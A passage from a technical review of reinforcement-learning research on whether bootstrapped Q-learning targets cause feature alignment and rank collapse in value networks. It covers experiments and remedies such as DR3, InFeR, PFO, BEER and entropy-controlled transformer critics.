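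The effect depends on which next action the target uses. If every following pair also appears in the data as a starting pair, the sum of squared lengths includes φ′ too. Lengthening the features then adds more to that sum than to the dot product, so the best solution is to shrink them all. But if the target uses an action that isn't in the data, the first term doesn't limit the length of φ′, and the dot product can keep growing.

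The authors tested this by training networks on a small sample of recorded play from two Atari games. They compared four kinds of target:

- Monte Carlo returns
- bootstrapped targets that use the next action recorded in the data
- bootstrapped targets that draw the next action afresh from the policy that produced the data
- ordinary Q-learning targets, which use the best next action

The dot products stayed low and flat with the first two and kept rising with the other two, even where the average predicted value had settled. The alignment appeared when the targets relied on predictions for actions that the network had never been trained on, even if those actions were typical of the data, so bootstrapping alone did not cause it.

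Aligned features can make training unstable. Suppose a state has a single feature equal to 1, the next state's feature is 2, and the reward is zero. With an output weight of w and a discount γ of 0.99, the prediction is w and the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, training raises it toward the target, but this moves the target further away. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with fixed features and a linear output, this kind of learning fails to converge whenever the summed dot products reach 1/γ times the summed squared lengths. When they started two offline methods from a network that already played well and had small dot products, the dot products rose and play got worse, although the training error stayed small.

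Their remedy, DR3, adds the sum of φ · φ′ to the loss so that training pushes successive features apart. They combined it with two offline methods: CQL, which lowers the predicted values of actions that the data don't support, and REM, which trains many Q-functions together. The scores below are averages over training on 17 Atari games. The first two datasets are random samples from a recording of another agent's play, and the third is the earliest tenth of that recording, when the agent was still playing badly.

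| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

DR3 also helped on harder mazes for a simulated four-legged robot. On one large maze, after three million training steps, CQL with DR3 scored 26.3 and CQL alone scored 0.3. Even with DR3, though, scores on Atari fell from their peak when training went on long enough.

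The effective rank of the features also typically stopped collapsing, although DR3 contains no term for rank. Smaller dot products don't guarantee this, since halving all features would cut every dot product to a quarter and leave the effective rank unchanged. Features can also grow longer, and their dot products larger, without losing any directions. Alignment and low rank are therefore different problems, but alignment may contribute to low rank, because features that keep turning towards their successors along an episode can end up pointing the same way. DR3 raised CQL's median score by 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for the penalty that Kumar and colleagues had earlier designed to keep the rank up. This fits the idea that alignment is closer to the cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because DR3 also changes feature lengths and stability.

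### When bootstrapping builds features

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that bootstrapping can also create useful features. Temporal-difference learning covers methods, including Q-learning, that train a value estimate on bootstrapped targets.

The proof by Li and colleagues concerns a family of tasks built for the purpose. An episode has H stages, and at each one the agent observes a list of d numbers. The values of the actions depend on squares and products of these numbers. The critic, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, has no advance information about which ones matter. The proof compares a normal first update with one that used the same data and targets but changed only the output layer. In an idealised version without sampling noise, the normal update picked up 2(d + 1) times as much of the useful pattern,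 or 22 times with ten numbers per observation. The advantage came from changes to the hidden layer, so a bootstrapped target had improved the features.

They then looked at tasks in which only the last stage gives a reward. If the agent acts at random, every action before the last stage has the same value, so there is no difference between actions to learn from. But once the critic for the last stage roughly estimates which action is better in which state, the maximum in the Q-learning target gives some states higher values than others. The critic for the stage before can then learn which actions lead to those states, and so on back to the start. All the critics keep improving together, even before the later ones are accurate, with only one training step between refreshes of the target network. The main part of the error falls exponentially with the number of updates, and the rest comes from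 limited data and limited width.

This shows that bootstrapping doesn't always degrade features, but the setting leaves out much of what drives the losses described above. Each stage has its own network, so changing the features of one state cannot align the next state's features with them, and the alignment term in DR3 would be zero. Every update also uses fresh episodes, whereas the DR3 experiments trained one network for millions of steps on the same recordings. Finally, the proof only requires the number of updates to grow roughly in proportion to Hd, so it doesn't describe training that continues far beyond that.

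In this proof, the part of the error bound that comes from limited width shrinks as the hidden layer grows. The bound gives no sign that width itself is harmful, although an upper bound on the error doesn't measure how large critics perform. To keep the total loss from wrong choices low over T episodes, Li and colleagues require a width that grows roughly with d⁶ and with the two-thirds power of T/H.

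## Experiments showing that bootstrapping lowers the rank of Q-networks

Analyses of kernel regression and deep linear networks make a loss of rank plausible, but neither model behaves exactly like the networks people train with Q-learning. Kumar and colleagues therefore tracked the effective rank of ordinary Q-networks during training. The claim that bootstrapping causes rank collapse comes from their experiments.

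### A maze, Atari games and simulated robots

The maze is a gridworld of 16 by 16 cells with randomly placed walls. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its task is to stay close to a fixed goal. The maze is small enough that the correct Q-values can be computed exactly and compared with what a network learns. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its input is a list of random numbers for each cell rather than the cell's coordinates, and the numbers are smoothed so that neighbouring cells have similar lists.

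The authors trained DQN, which has 512 features, on five Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. For the simulated robots, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions such as the forces applied at each joint. SAC trains one network to choose actions and a critic to estimate their value, and the critic learns from bootstrapped targets.

The experiments covered each kind of task both offline and online. The main offline Atari dataset was a random 5% of 50 million transitions recorded while another DQN agent was learning. In the online runs, the agent trained on a stored pool of transitions and kept adding new ones. Rank was measured by applying the 99% rule to the features of a random batch. In the paper's additional experiments, these batches held 2,048 transitions, well above the number of features, so batch size did not cap the measured rank.

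### Falling rank on fixed datasets

In the offline runs, the rank dropped on all three kinds of task after an initial learning period. On Atari it often ended between 20 and 100, leaving 4% to 20% of the 512 directions active.

Scores generally fell along with the rank, and the collapse came right after performance peaked. This timing fits the theory, which predicts a loss of rank once the targets come close to the previous predictions. But a third factor that damaged both rank and scores could produce the same curves, so the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

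On the gridworld, the rank fell further when the network took 200 gradient steps on each set of targets than when it took 10. This fits the behavior of deep linear networks, in which the gap between large and small singular values widens the longer they train on each set of targets.

Another experiment tested whether the rank collapsed because the network had seen too little data. The rank still collapsed in Atari runs with four times as many transitions, 10 million instead of 2.5 million. Both datasets are random samples of the same recording, so this comparison varies the amount of data but not the kind.

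### More updates for each new observation

Standard DQN makes one update for every four steps of an Atari game. In the online Atari runs, more frequent updates made the rank fall earlier and further, and the scores were lower. More frequent updates are meant to help an agent learn more from the same experience, which matters when experience is hard to collect.

Part of this could reflect the total amount of training, since an agent that makes eight times as many updates per step has trained eight times as long by the time it has seen the same data. But when agents were compared after equal numbers of updates, those with more updates per step still had lower rank in all but one of the five games. Their pool of data had changed more slowly per update, which made their training closer to offline learning.

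Results on simulated robots were mixed. On three simpler tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the rank of SAC's Q-networks rose and the agents did well even with many updates per step. On the more complex Ant task, more updates lowered both rank and performance. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't lower the rank in every setting, although rank and performance moved together on all four tasks.

The rank also collapsed in data-efficient Rainbow, a variant of DQN that combines several improvements and makes four updates per step. One improvement is the multi-step target, which adds up 20 real rewards before using the network's estimate. If every step brought the same reward and the discount factor were 0.99, real rewards would make up about 18% of such a target, compared with 1% of a one-step target. In the kernel example with two states, this larger share would reduce the final ratio between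 average and offset from 50 to about 6. The collapse suggests that a moderate increase in outside signal may not be enough to prevent it. But data-efficient Rainbow differs from DQN in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of multi-step targets.

### Ruling out other causes

Several things besides bootstrapping could lower the rank of a Q-network. The authors removed them one at a time.

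When the network was trained on the gridworld by ordinary supervised learning on the correct Q-values, its rank stayed much higher than under Q-learning. Neither the inputs nor the correct Q-values, then, forced the features into a few directions.

An offline Q-network can assign high values to actions that are missing from the data, and the maximum in the target then selects those overestimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers those values, but the rank still fell on all five Atari games, and scores dropped sharply as training went on. The final ranks were lower than DQN's, which the authors attribute to the extra term in CQL's loss.

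In Q-learning, the policy can change during training because the best action in a state can change whenever the values do. One experiment removed this source of change by training the network to evaluate a fixed policy, with targets that average over that policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. The rank still fell on both the smaller and the larger Atari datasets.

A network might lose rank because it started from poor weights or because earlier targets had a lasting effect on them. One experiment tested this by giving the network new random weights at the start of every round, and the rank still collapsed. Only the targets carried over from the previous network, so the loss of rank must have come through them.

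The final experiment replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns and kept everything else the same. The rank rose during training and levelled off on all five games, with both amounts of data. This is the most direct evidence that bootstrapping lowers the rank.

Monte Carlo returns differ from bootstrapped targets in two other ways, but the remaining controls make both unlikely explanations for the difference in rank. First, Monte Carlo targets never change during training. Changing targets can damage a network by themselves, as Sokar and colleagues found when they reshuffled the labels of an image classifier. But the reinitialised networks each trained on one fixed set of targets and still lost rank. Second, Monte Carlo returns are noisy, and a network may need extra directions to fit the noise, which would raise its rank. But the correct values on the gridworld contain no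 noise, and training on them also kept the rank high.

Bootstrapping may lower the rank only when the targets can use next actions that are not in the recording. The targets in the fixed-policy runs could use such actions, and in the DR3 experiments successive features aligned only when the targets could do so. Kumar and colleagues did not report the rank for that comparison, so it is unclear whether bootstrapping from recorded actions would also lower it. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from a larger set of experiments that bootstrapping alone is not enough to explain the collapse.

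### Losing the ability to fit the correct values

A low rank is a problem only if the remaining directions can't produce the values the network needs. Kumar and colleagues tested for this on the gridworld by taking the network's features at different points in training and measuring how well the best possible output weights could fit the correct Q-values.

The error rose steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict the correct values at all. The test used the best available output weights, so the error came from the features rather than from a badly trained last layer.

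When each cell instead had its own separate input, so that neighbouring cells no longer looked alike, the rank ended only about five below that of a network trained on the correct values. The fitting error went down during training, and the agent learned a good policy. This contrast agrees with the kernel model, in which differences between similar inputs are the weak directions that repeated fitting removes. It also suggests that the severity of the collapse depends on how similar the network's inputs are across a task's states.

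Nobody can compute the correct values for Atari games, so the experiments there measured the error on the bootstrapped targets instead. In Seaquest and Asterix, agents that made more updates per step had a larger error. In Seaquest, the error grew as the rank fell, and the score stopped improving. More training on the same data would normally reduce the training error, so the larger error is some evidence that the networks had become less able to fit their targets. This evidence is weaker than the gridworld test because each agent produces its own targets, and some agents' targets may be larger or harder to fit than others'.

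### A penalty that raises the rank

If low rank causes poor performance, raising the rank should help. Effective rank itself is unsuitable as a training objective because it is a count that changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The authors instead added a penalty based on the largest and smallest singular values of the features in a batch:

penalty = σ_max² − σ_min²

If all five singular values are 20, the penalty is zero. If they are 90, 6, 3.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is about 8,100. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the largest singular value or raising the smallest. The penalty was multiplied by 0.001 before being added to the loss.

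On the gridworld, the rank then declined gently and levelled off, much as it does in supervised learning, and performance improved. On Atari, the penalty generally raised the rank. The table shows the penalty's effect on the median score over 16 games.

| Setting | Method | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 5% of the recording | DQN | +74.5% |
| Offline, 5% of the recording | CQL | +14.1% |
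| Online, many updates per step | Rainbow | +20.6% |
| Online, many updates per step | DQN | −11.5% |

Offline DQN improved on all 16 games, offline CQL on 11 and online Rainbow on 12. These gains are relative, and DQN usually does badly on small offline datasets, so its 74.5% gain may amount to few points. The strength of the penalty was chosen using five of the 16 games, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new games.

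An intervention like this is better evidence of causation than seeing rank and performance fall together. Pong adds a little support, because on the larger offline dataset the penalty failed to raise the rank and the agent also performed poorly.

But the penalty affects more than rank, because it also falls when all features shrink by the same factor, as the dot products in DR3 do. In the steep list, lowering the singular value of 90 by 0.1 reduces the penalty by 18, while raising the value of 0.2 by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.05. The penalty therefore mainly pushes down the largest singular value. Some of the benefit could come from shorter features, which have smaller dot products between successive states and may make training more stable.

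The 11.5% loss with online DQN is also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that higher rank means better performance. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not fully solve the problem. It relies on the bootstrapped targets to make the features useful, they note, so it can preserve directions that represent nothing useful.

The DR3 experiments included a clearer exception. Adding DR3 to REM, the method that trains many Q-functions together, lowered the rank and raised the scores. The rank had not collapsed in either version. Kumar and colleagues suspect that REM's many randomised targets keep its rank high without making the features useful. They interpret the earlier experiments as showing a correlation between extremely low rank and poor performance, which does not rule out high-rank features that perform badly.

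### One network size per task

None of these experiments tests whether larger networks lose more rank, because Kumar and colleagues used only one standard DQN on Atari and one standard network on the gridworld.

Two experiments used networks of other sizes, but neither tests scaling. Data-efficient Rainbow has a smaller network than standard Rainbow, and its rank collapsed too. But it also uses longer multi-step targets and more updates per step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The other experiment, a check on the measure of rank, used a deep linear network on the gridworld with one feature for every state-action pair, or up to 1,280 features for 256 cells and five actions. The rank fell there as well, which shows that collapse is not limited to narrow layers. But this network had no activation functions and was not compared with a narrower one of the same kind.

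They describe the collapse as making high-capacity networks behave like low-capacity ones. This fairly describes their Atari networks, but testing whether larger networks lose more would require changing the width or depth while keeping the task, the data and the number of updates fixed.

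## Whether low rank is what harms performance

Kumar and colleagues found low rank and poor scores together, but the penalty they used to raise the rank also changed the length of the features. That leaves three possible explanations:

- Low rank causes poor performance, because the network can no longer give different values to states that need them.
- Poor performance causes low rank. An agent that never finds a reward trains on targets close to zero, and a network needs hardly any features to output zero.
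- Something else causes both. Dying neurons or runaway value estimates, for example, could lower the rank and the score separately.

These can also combine, since low rank could make an agent play worse, and worse play could lower the rank further.

In offline training, the agent never acts while it is learning, so its score cannot affect the data or the features. This rules out a low score as the cause of low rank. If rank and score fall together offline, either low rank lowers the score or something else lowers both.

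### A correlation that depends on the settings

Gulcehre and colleagues tested how general the correlation is by training offline agents on Atari games, on a set of small diagnostic tasks called bsuite, and on a three-dimensional DeepMind Lab task that requires memory. They measured rank by the same 99% rule as Kumar and colleagues. On Atari, one set of runs covered 12 learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.00001 to 0.01 over 20 million updates. Another covered 128 changes to the activation function, the amount of data and other settings.

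When training used a single algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, networks with higher rank tended to score higher. Across a wider range of models and settings, this correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank played as well as the best networks in the narrower comparison, and some with high rank played badly.

Across 256 configurations on the games Asterix and Gravitar, rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. ReLU networks with above-median rank scored 0.09 higher than the rest on Asterix and 1.15 higher on Gravitar, on a normalised scale. With tanh the differences were 0.01 and 0.19, and most comparisons of this kind were not statistically significant. Gulcehre and colleagues sorted finished runs by rank rather than changing the rank, and they acknowledge that other factors could explain these differences.

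They also measured how much each setting changes the rank. The table shows the effect on the final rank of a ReLU network trained on all the Asterix data with a learning rate of 0.0003. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 8.

| Change | Effect on final rank |
|---|---|
| Tanh instead of ReLU | +67 |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 | −54 |
| Target network refreshed every 200 steps, not 2,500 | −15 |
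| 5% of the data | +5 |

Switching to tanh, like some other changes, raised the rank a great deal without reliably improving play. CURL, an extra loss that trains the network to match an image with an altered copy of it, prevented rank collapse when its weight was very large, but the agents then played worse.

Architecture can affect rank more than the task does. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports that the lowest rank reached inside a network had no detectable relation to the rank of the target task, which ranged from 1 to 64. The collapse depended on depth and activation function, although this result applies to early layers, not the last one.

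### Three phases of offline training

A smaller learning rate lowers the rank, even though large training steps are the usual cause of dead neurons. Gulcehre and colleagues explain this by dividing the training of an offline ReLU network into phases.

The rank drops sharply within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then starts to recover. The network is learning simple behaviour during this drop, which does no visible harm. The rank then keeps rising and levels off while the agent learns more complex behaviour and scores well. If training goes on long enough, the rank may collapse again, often to 1, and performance usually collapses with it. Many neurons are dead by then, whereas few are dead during the early drop.

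Not every run goes through all three phases. The agent did on Ms. Pac-Man, but on Ice Hockey, where most of the data came from random exploration, it never left the first. A very small learning rate also keeps a network in the first phase, and a very large one soon moves it into the third, so the rank is low at both extremes. A single low rank measurement could therefore come from a network that has barely begun to learn or from one whose neurons have died.

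The paper suggests that the final collapse may start with errors in the predicted values of actions missing from the data. These errors would then cause both low rank and poor play. In most of the Atari games examined, networks with larger value errors had lower rank, but this correlation doesn't show which came first.

### Collapse without bootstrapping and failure without collapse

Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping alone does not explain rank collapse. Their tanh networks kept a high rank despite training on bootstrapped targets. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions without bootstrapping, also led to dead neurons and rank collapse at high learning rates. But Q-learning collapsed at lower learning rates than behaviour cloning, so bootstrapping still seems to make ReLU networks more prone to collapse. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues'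 Monte Carlo experiment, which changed the targets but not the network.

At ordinary learning rates, behaviour cloning had a much higher rank than DQN but scored lower. This is weak evidence on whether low rank harms performance, because an agent that copies recorded play can hardly do better than the recording.

Another experiment gave clearer evidence that an agent's performance can collapse without a loss of rank. Researchers trained an online agent for 50 million frames and copied it. They then stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the data the original produced. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed. With Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose and its score still fell, though on most games it fell less than with Q-learning.

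Kumar and colleagues could accept most of this. Gulcehre and colleagues note that Kumar's paper never explicitly claimed that low rank causes poor performance. They also found a strong correlation between rank and performance in a setting much like that paper's, with a ReLU network trained for a long time on a fixed dataset. Performance there was poor only when the rank was severely low. A lack of correlation across many settings also doesn't rule out a causal effect. For instance, a large CURL weight may raise the rank but damage the features in some other way, which would hide any benefit of the higher rank.

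Even on this defence, low rank is at most one of several causes of failure. Dead neurons are a rival explanation even in ReLU networks. They lower the rank, but they also block the training signal from passing through them to earlier layers, and effective rank does not measure that damage.

### Measuring and protecting the ability to fit new targets

Lyle and colleagues (2022) studied loss of plasticity, which they called capacity loss. They too measured it by the error that remains after a fixed number of updates on new targets.

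The first test of this did not use reinforcement learning. Networks were trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network, which was replaced with a new one 30 times. Later targets were harder to fit, especially for small networks, but networks with around a million parameters got better at fitting new targets.

They then took networks from different points in the training of three Atari agents and trained each on random targets for 50,000 steps. On average, capacity fell modestly in most games, including some with frequent rewards. Feature rank declined consistently only in games where rewards are rare. A network can therefore lose some capacity without a matching fall in rank.

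In hard games where the Rainbow agent scored below human level, agents with low feature rank mostly scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to do better. In one run on a version of Pong with rare rewards, the agent made progress only after its features had recovered from a collapse. Lyle and colleagues took this as evidence that agents need high enough rank to learn, but that rank alone is not enough. However, poor performance may partly cause low rank, because agents that find few rewards have little to represent.

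Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization or InFeR, helps to separate the two. It adds ten extra outputs to the network, each a weighted sum of the features, and penalises them for drifting from their initial values:

penalty = sum over the ten outputs of (current output − 100 × initial output)²

The factor of 100 amplifies the initial differences between inputs. To reproduce ten different output patterns, the features must keep enough directions to distinguish inputs.

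Across 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow overall. The largest gains came in games where Rainbow was far below human level, but InFeR slowed progress in some others, including Asteroids and James Bond. The clearest gain was in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Double DQN, a simpler agent, earned nothing there in training. When InFeR was added, Double DQN overtook standard Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though it explored only by taking occasional random actions.

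*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that InFeR gives the agent no extra information about the environment. Its success is therefore hard to explain if collapsed features are merely a symptom of not finding rewards. Protecting the network must have helped the agent learn.

But a follow-up test suggests that a shortage of directions in the last layer was not the main problem. Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow's last layer the features of a second, untrained network alongside the learned ones. This added directions without constraining the learned features, and scores were about the same as for plain Rainbow. They concluded that InFeR works by changing how the whole network learns. In the games where InFeR had lowered scores, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the disadvantage, which suggests that InFeR's penalty had been using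 up features those games needed.

### Collapse in a policy-gradient method

Moalla, Miele and colleagues found in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) that rank can also collapse in networks that do not predict values. They studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. In PPO, an actor outputs a probability for each action, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a critic had predicted. The critic's training targets are partly bootstrapped. The actor has no such targets, although the critic's predictions influence its updates.

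PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then collects a new batch. The experiments used six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per setting. Each robot task had one setup with ReLU and one with tanh. The actor's rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups, including three with tanh. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. More passes over each batch made the rank fall sooner.

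In the worst cases, every neuron in the actor's last hidden layer was dead. The output depended only on a constant, so the actor used the same action probabilities in every state. Low rank prevents good play here, because no choice of output weights can make the agent respond to the state. In the Atari game Phoenix, the actor collapsed while the critic's rank was still high, so a collapsed critic was not the cause.

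In most environments, by contrast, the critic's rank fell markedly only after performance had declined and rewards had become rarer, which suggests that poor play lowered the rank. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare from the start, the critic's rank collapsed before the actor's.

Low rank also weakens a safeguard in PPO. Once an action's probability in a state has changed by more than a set proportion, PPO stops using examples of that action in that state to push it further. This works only if updates for one state have little effect on others. Suppose the actor chooses between two actions and has a single working feature, equal to 1 in one state and 2 in another. In both states, an action that turned out well has a probability of 0.5, and the limit on changes is 20%. Updates from the first state continue until the probability there reaches 0.6. Because both states use the same output weights,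 these updates also raise the probability in the second state to 0.69, well past its limit.

Moalla and colleagues observed the largest violations when the representation was poor. They found no significant correlation at higher ranks, and on Atari the problems seemed to begin at single-digit ranks. This again suggests that low rank becomes harmful below some threshold, rather than that each extra direction brings a steady benefit.

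Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), penalises how far the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions move while the actor trains on a batch:

penalty = sum of ‖current inputs − inputs when the batch was collected‖²

PFO acts on the inputs to ReLU neurons because a dead neuron passes no training signal back. On the Atari games Phoenix and Name This Game, PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead neurons and prevented performance from collapsing. It also stopped the neurons' inputs from growing. Without PFO, they grew throughout training, even before the rank fell. That growth could be causing both the low rank and the performance collapse, so these results don't show that raising the rank improved performance.

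Sharing all layers but the last between the actor and critic lowered the highest ranks in Phoenix and Name This Game, but fewer runs collapsed and some scored better. In Gravitar, sharing made the rank collapse and ruined performance. It also became harmful in Phoenix when 90% of the rewards were hidden at random. So a moderately lower rank was harmless or even useful as long as rewards were frequent.

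### Can the rank be too high?

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* against raising the rank without limit, because the extra directions might let a network fit noise in its targets. Their method, BEER, penalises similarity between successive features only when it is too great for the Q-values to be correct.

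The limit follows from the definition of a Q-value. If Q is the product of the features φ and the output weights w, correct values satisfy

r = (φ − γφ′) · w

where φ′ stands for the average features of the next state and action. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so φ − γφ′ must be at least as long as |r| / ‖w‖. Squaring and rearranging gives

φ · φ′ ≤ ( ‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ′‖² − r² / ‖w‖² ) / 2γ

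Suppose both feature vectors have length 1, the output weights have length 2, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The cosine similarity between the features can then be at most 0.87. If the reward is zero, the limit is at least 1. No cosine exceeds 1, so BEER has no effect on steps without a reward, whereas DR3 still pushes successive features apart.

In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing task, BEER had a lower rank than DQN and InFeR but more accurate values late in training and better scores. In a small gridworld, it had the highest rank of the three and again the most accurate values. These results contradict the idea that a higher rank is always better.

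Across 12 harder robot-control tasks with ten seeds each, BEER's average best score was 536, compared with 335 for SAC, 272 for InFeR, 265 for TD3 (a method related to SAC) and 223 for DR3. These gains are large, but they don't show that the other methods did worse because their rank was too high. BEER changes the angles between particular features, which changes the rank. Testing whether excessive rank harms performance would require adding directions without changing those angles.

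### Critics that collapse and keep learning

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows both rank and value estimates within each of 612 runs of SAC and TD3 on five simulated robot tasks. The critics had two layers of 2,048 neurons, and training made 2 to 16 updates for each new observation.

On HalfCheetah, the critics lost much of their rank, and more than three quarters of their neurons went dormant. Yet even with 16 updates per observation, the agents' returns kept rising through 60,000 steps, so collapse on this scale doesn't necessarily stop learning. It may still have hurt performance, because periodically resetting the critic improved the final return in all six paired comparisons. One run that continued to 200,000 steps ended below half of its best return, and its value estimates had grown to more than 1,000.

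On Walker2d and Ant, some critics' value estimates and errors grew until a safety rule stopped the run. Bu and colleagues checked which measurements at step 15,000 could predict this divergence. In the table, a score of 0.5 means the prediction was no better than guessing, and 1 means it was perfect.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
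| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Falling rank was about as good a warning of divergence as growing value estimates, but it usually didn't come first. In 24 runs that diverged, rank departed from its earlier level in 14, typically about 500 steps after the value estimates did. This order is consistent with runaway values, or whatever drives them, also damaging the features, and is hard to reconcile with falling rank being the trigger.

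High rank did not guarantee good performance either. The Walker2d runs were repeated with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. In 32 pairs of runs, 17 of the ordinary critics diverged, while none of the normalised critics did, and the normalised critics kept a high rank. But in the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it.

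### Controlling the number of directions

Some studies have deliberately raised or lowered the rank. *SPHERE* (2026) adds a term to PPO's loss that encourages a network to use its directions evenly. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, this raised the average success rate from 0.36 to 0.54. Reversing the term's sign lowered the effective rank and reduced the success rate to 0.20. This shows that the term affects both rank and success, but as the paper points out, it does not isolate the effect of rank on success. *R2R2* (2026) has the same limitation. Its penalty on redundant features kept the rank high and improved performance on a humanoid running task with 20 updates per observation.

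A more direct method is to limit the number of directions. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, placed a fixed bottleneck after the feature layer. It projects the features z, which may number 256 or 512, onto k directions at right angles to one another:

h = Bᵀz

The matrix B is random and fixed, and the rest of the network receives only the k numbers in h, so training cannot raise the rank at that point above k.

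With ten seeds per setting, agents needed two directions to match the unrestricted agent on classic control tasks such as swinging up a jointed pendulum. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, one to three were enough. Full Atari games and simulated robots needed more, but the threshold below which learning failed was still small compared with the width of the network.

These results support part of the claim that low rank is harmful, because too few directions do cause failure. The experimenters set the number of directions themselves, so poor play could not have caused the low number. But the number needed can be very small, as the example of a perfect value function with a single feature suggests. The 20 to 100 directions left in the collapsed Atari networks of Kumar and colleagues may have been enough in number, though the comparison is loose because Todorov and Sabatelli used different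 algorithms and trained online.

The same reasoning casts doubt on some apparent benefits of high rank. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an improved method with ordinary DQN on the MinAtar version of Breakout. DQN's effective rank started at about 107 out of 128 and took 40 million steps to reach 119. DQN's score was furthest behind during that period. If a few directions can be enough for games of this kind, an effective rank that is lower by about 12 is unlikely to explain the difference in score.

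But a bottleneck differs from a collapse because the layers before it can still learn which information to send through, and the fixed projection uses its few directions evenly. When Todorov and Sabatelli replaced the fixed projection with a random one whose directions were not at right angles, the features of a humanoid agent grew rapidly and performance fell, although k was 8 both times. When they let training adjust the projection in Phoenix, rank and performance sometimes collapsed together at larger values of k. A network that loses directions during training may lose the ones it needs, and dead neurons or runaway values may prevent it from getting them back.

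## Whether larger value networks suffer more

To test whether larger networks lose more rank, researchers need to compare both scores and effective rank across network sizes. Many have compared scores, but few have also measured rank.

Making a network wider raises the highest rank its features could have, while making it deeper leaves that maximum unchanged. Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021), in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two by training SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using networks with 1 to 16 layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each. Wider networks scored higher at almost every depth, but with 256 neurons per layer, scores fell as the networks got deeper. So on this task, a larger bootstrapped critic did better when the added size came from width.

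### Transformer critics on robot tasks

Widening a value network does not always help. Dong and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with fixed datasets. The tasks fall into five groups: moving two cubes, moving three cubes, handling objects in a cluttered scene, solving a small button puzzle, and solving a large one. The critic is a transformer that takes each number in the state and the action as a separate input token. One extra token gathers information from the others, and the network computes the Q-value from it. Dong and colleagues kept the critic at two layers and raised its width from 128 to 1,024, which increased its size from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters.

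The fall in success from 46% to 6% happened on the two-cube tasks. The largest critic's predicted values also had sudden jumps and rapid oscillations, while small critics' values varied smoothly across states and actions. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted value can't rely on such erratic values, because a tiny change to an action may turn a high value into a low one.

Attention entropy fell as the critics grew and came close to zero in the largest ones. It fell least on the two puzzle groups, where the plain transformer gained slightly from size. This supports a link between attention and scaling, although there were only five groups of tasks. Depth made no difference. A four-layer critic, narrowed to keep it at about 26 million parameters, had the same attention collapse and also performed badly.

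### Steering attention entropy to a target

To find out whether the collapse of attention was doing the damage, Dong and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a high entropy H in each layer:

attention term = − average over layers of α · H

Training also adjusts the weight α, raising it when the entropy is below a chosen target and lowering it when the entropy is above, so the pressure to spread attention fades once it is spread widely enough. Each layer has its own α, and the token that gathers the value has separate ones. The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, and the search for a good target started at 80% of this maximum and continued separately for each group of tasks. For the two-cube tasks, the search ended at 3.0 in the first layer, the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 20 tokens.

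The full method, Transformer Q-Learning or TQL, also adds learned labels that distinguish state tokens from action tokens. Averaged over all 25 tasks, its largest critic succeeded only 40% of the time, a relative gain of 43% over its smallest. On the two-cube tasks, the largest critic succeeded 67% of the time. Success on those tasks dropped substantially when Dong and colleagues removed only the entropy term, so the labels do not account for the improvement.

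Earlier methods lost an average of 10.6% between the smallest and largest critics. They included FQL and floq, whose critics have no attention layers, so attention collapse cannot explain why those critics failed to benefit from their extra size. Entropy control may fix a problem specific to transformers and leave a more general one in place.

The experiments used only three random seeds, and some results varied widely between them. On one two-cube task, TQL's success rate was 60% with a standard deviation of 27 points. Dong and colleagues measured attention entropy but not feature rank, and feature rank can stay high when attention entropy is low. They also trained every critic in the size comparison on bootstrapped targets, and a plain transformer trained on Monte Carlo returns might have lost attention entropy too. Three techniques that stabilise attention in supervised learning raised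 entropy and success, but less reliably than TQL. Learning values may therefore pose an extra difficulty, but this result doesn't show that bootstrapping causes it.

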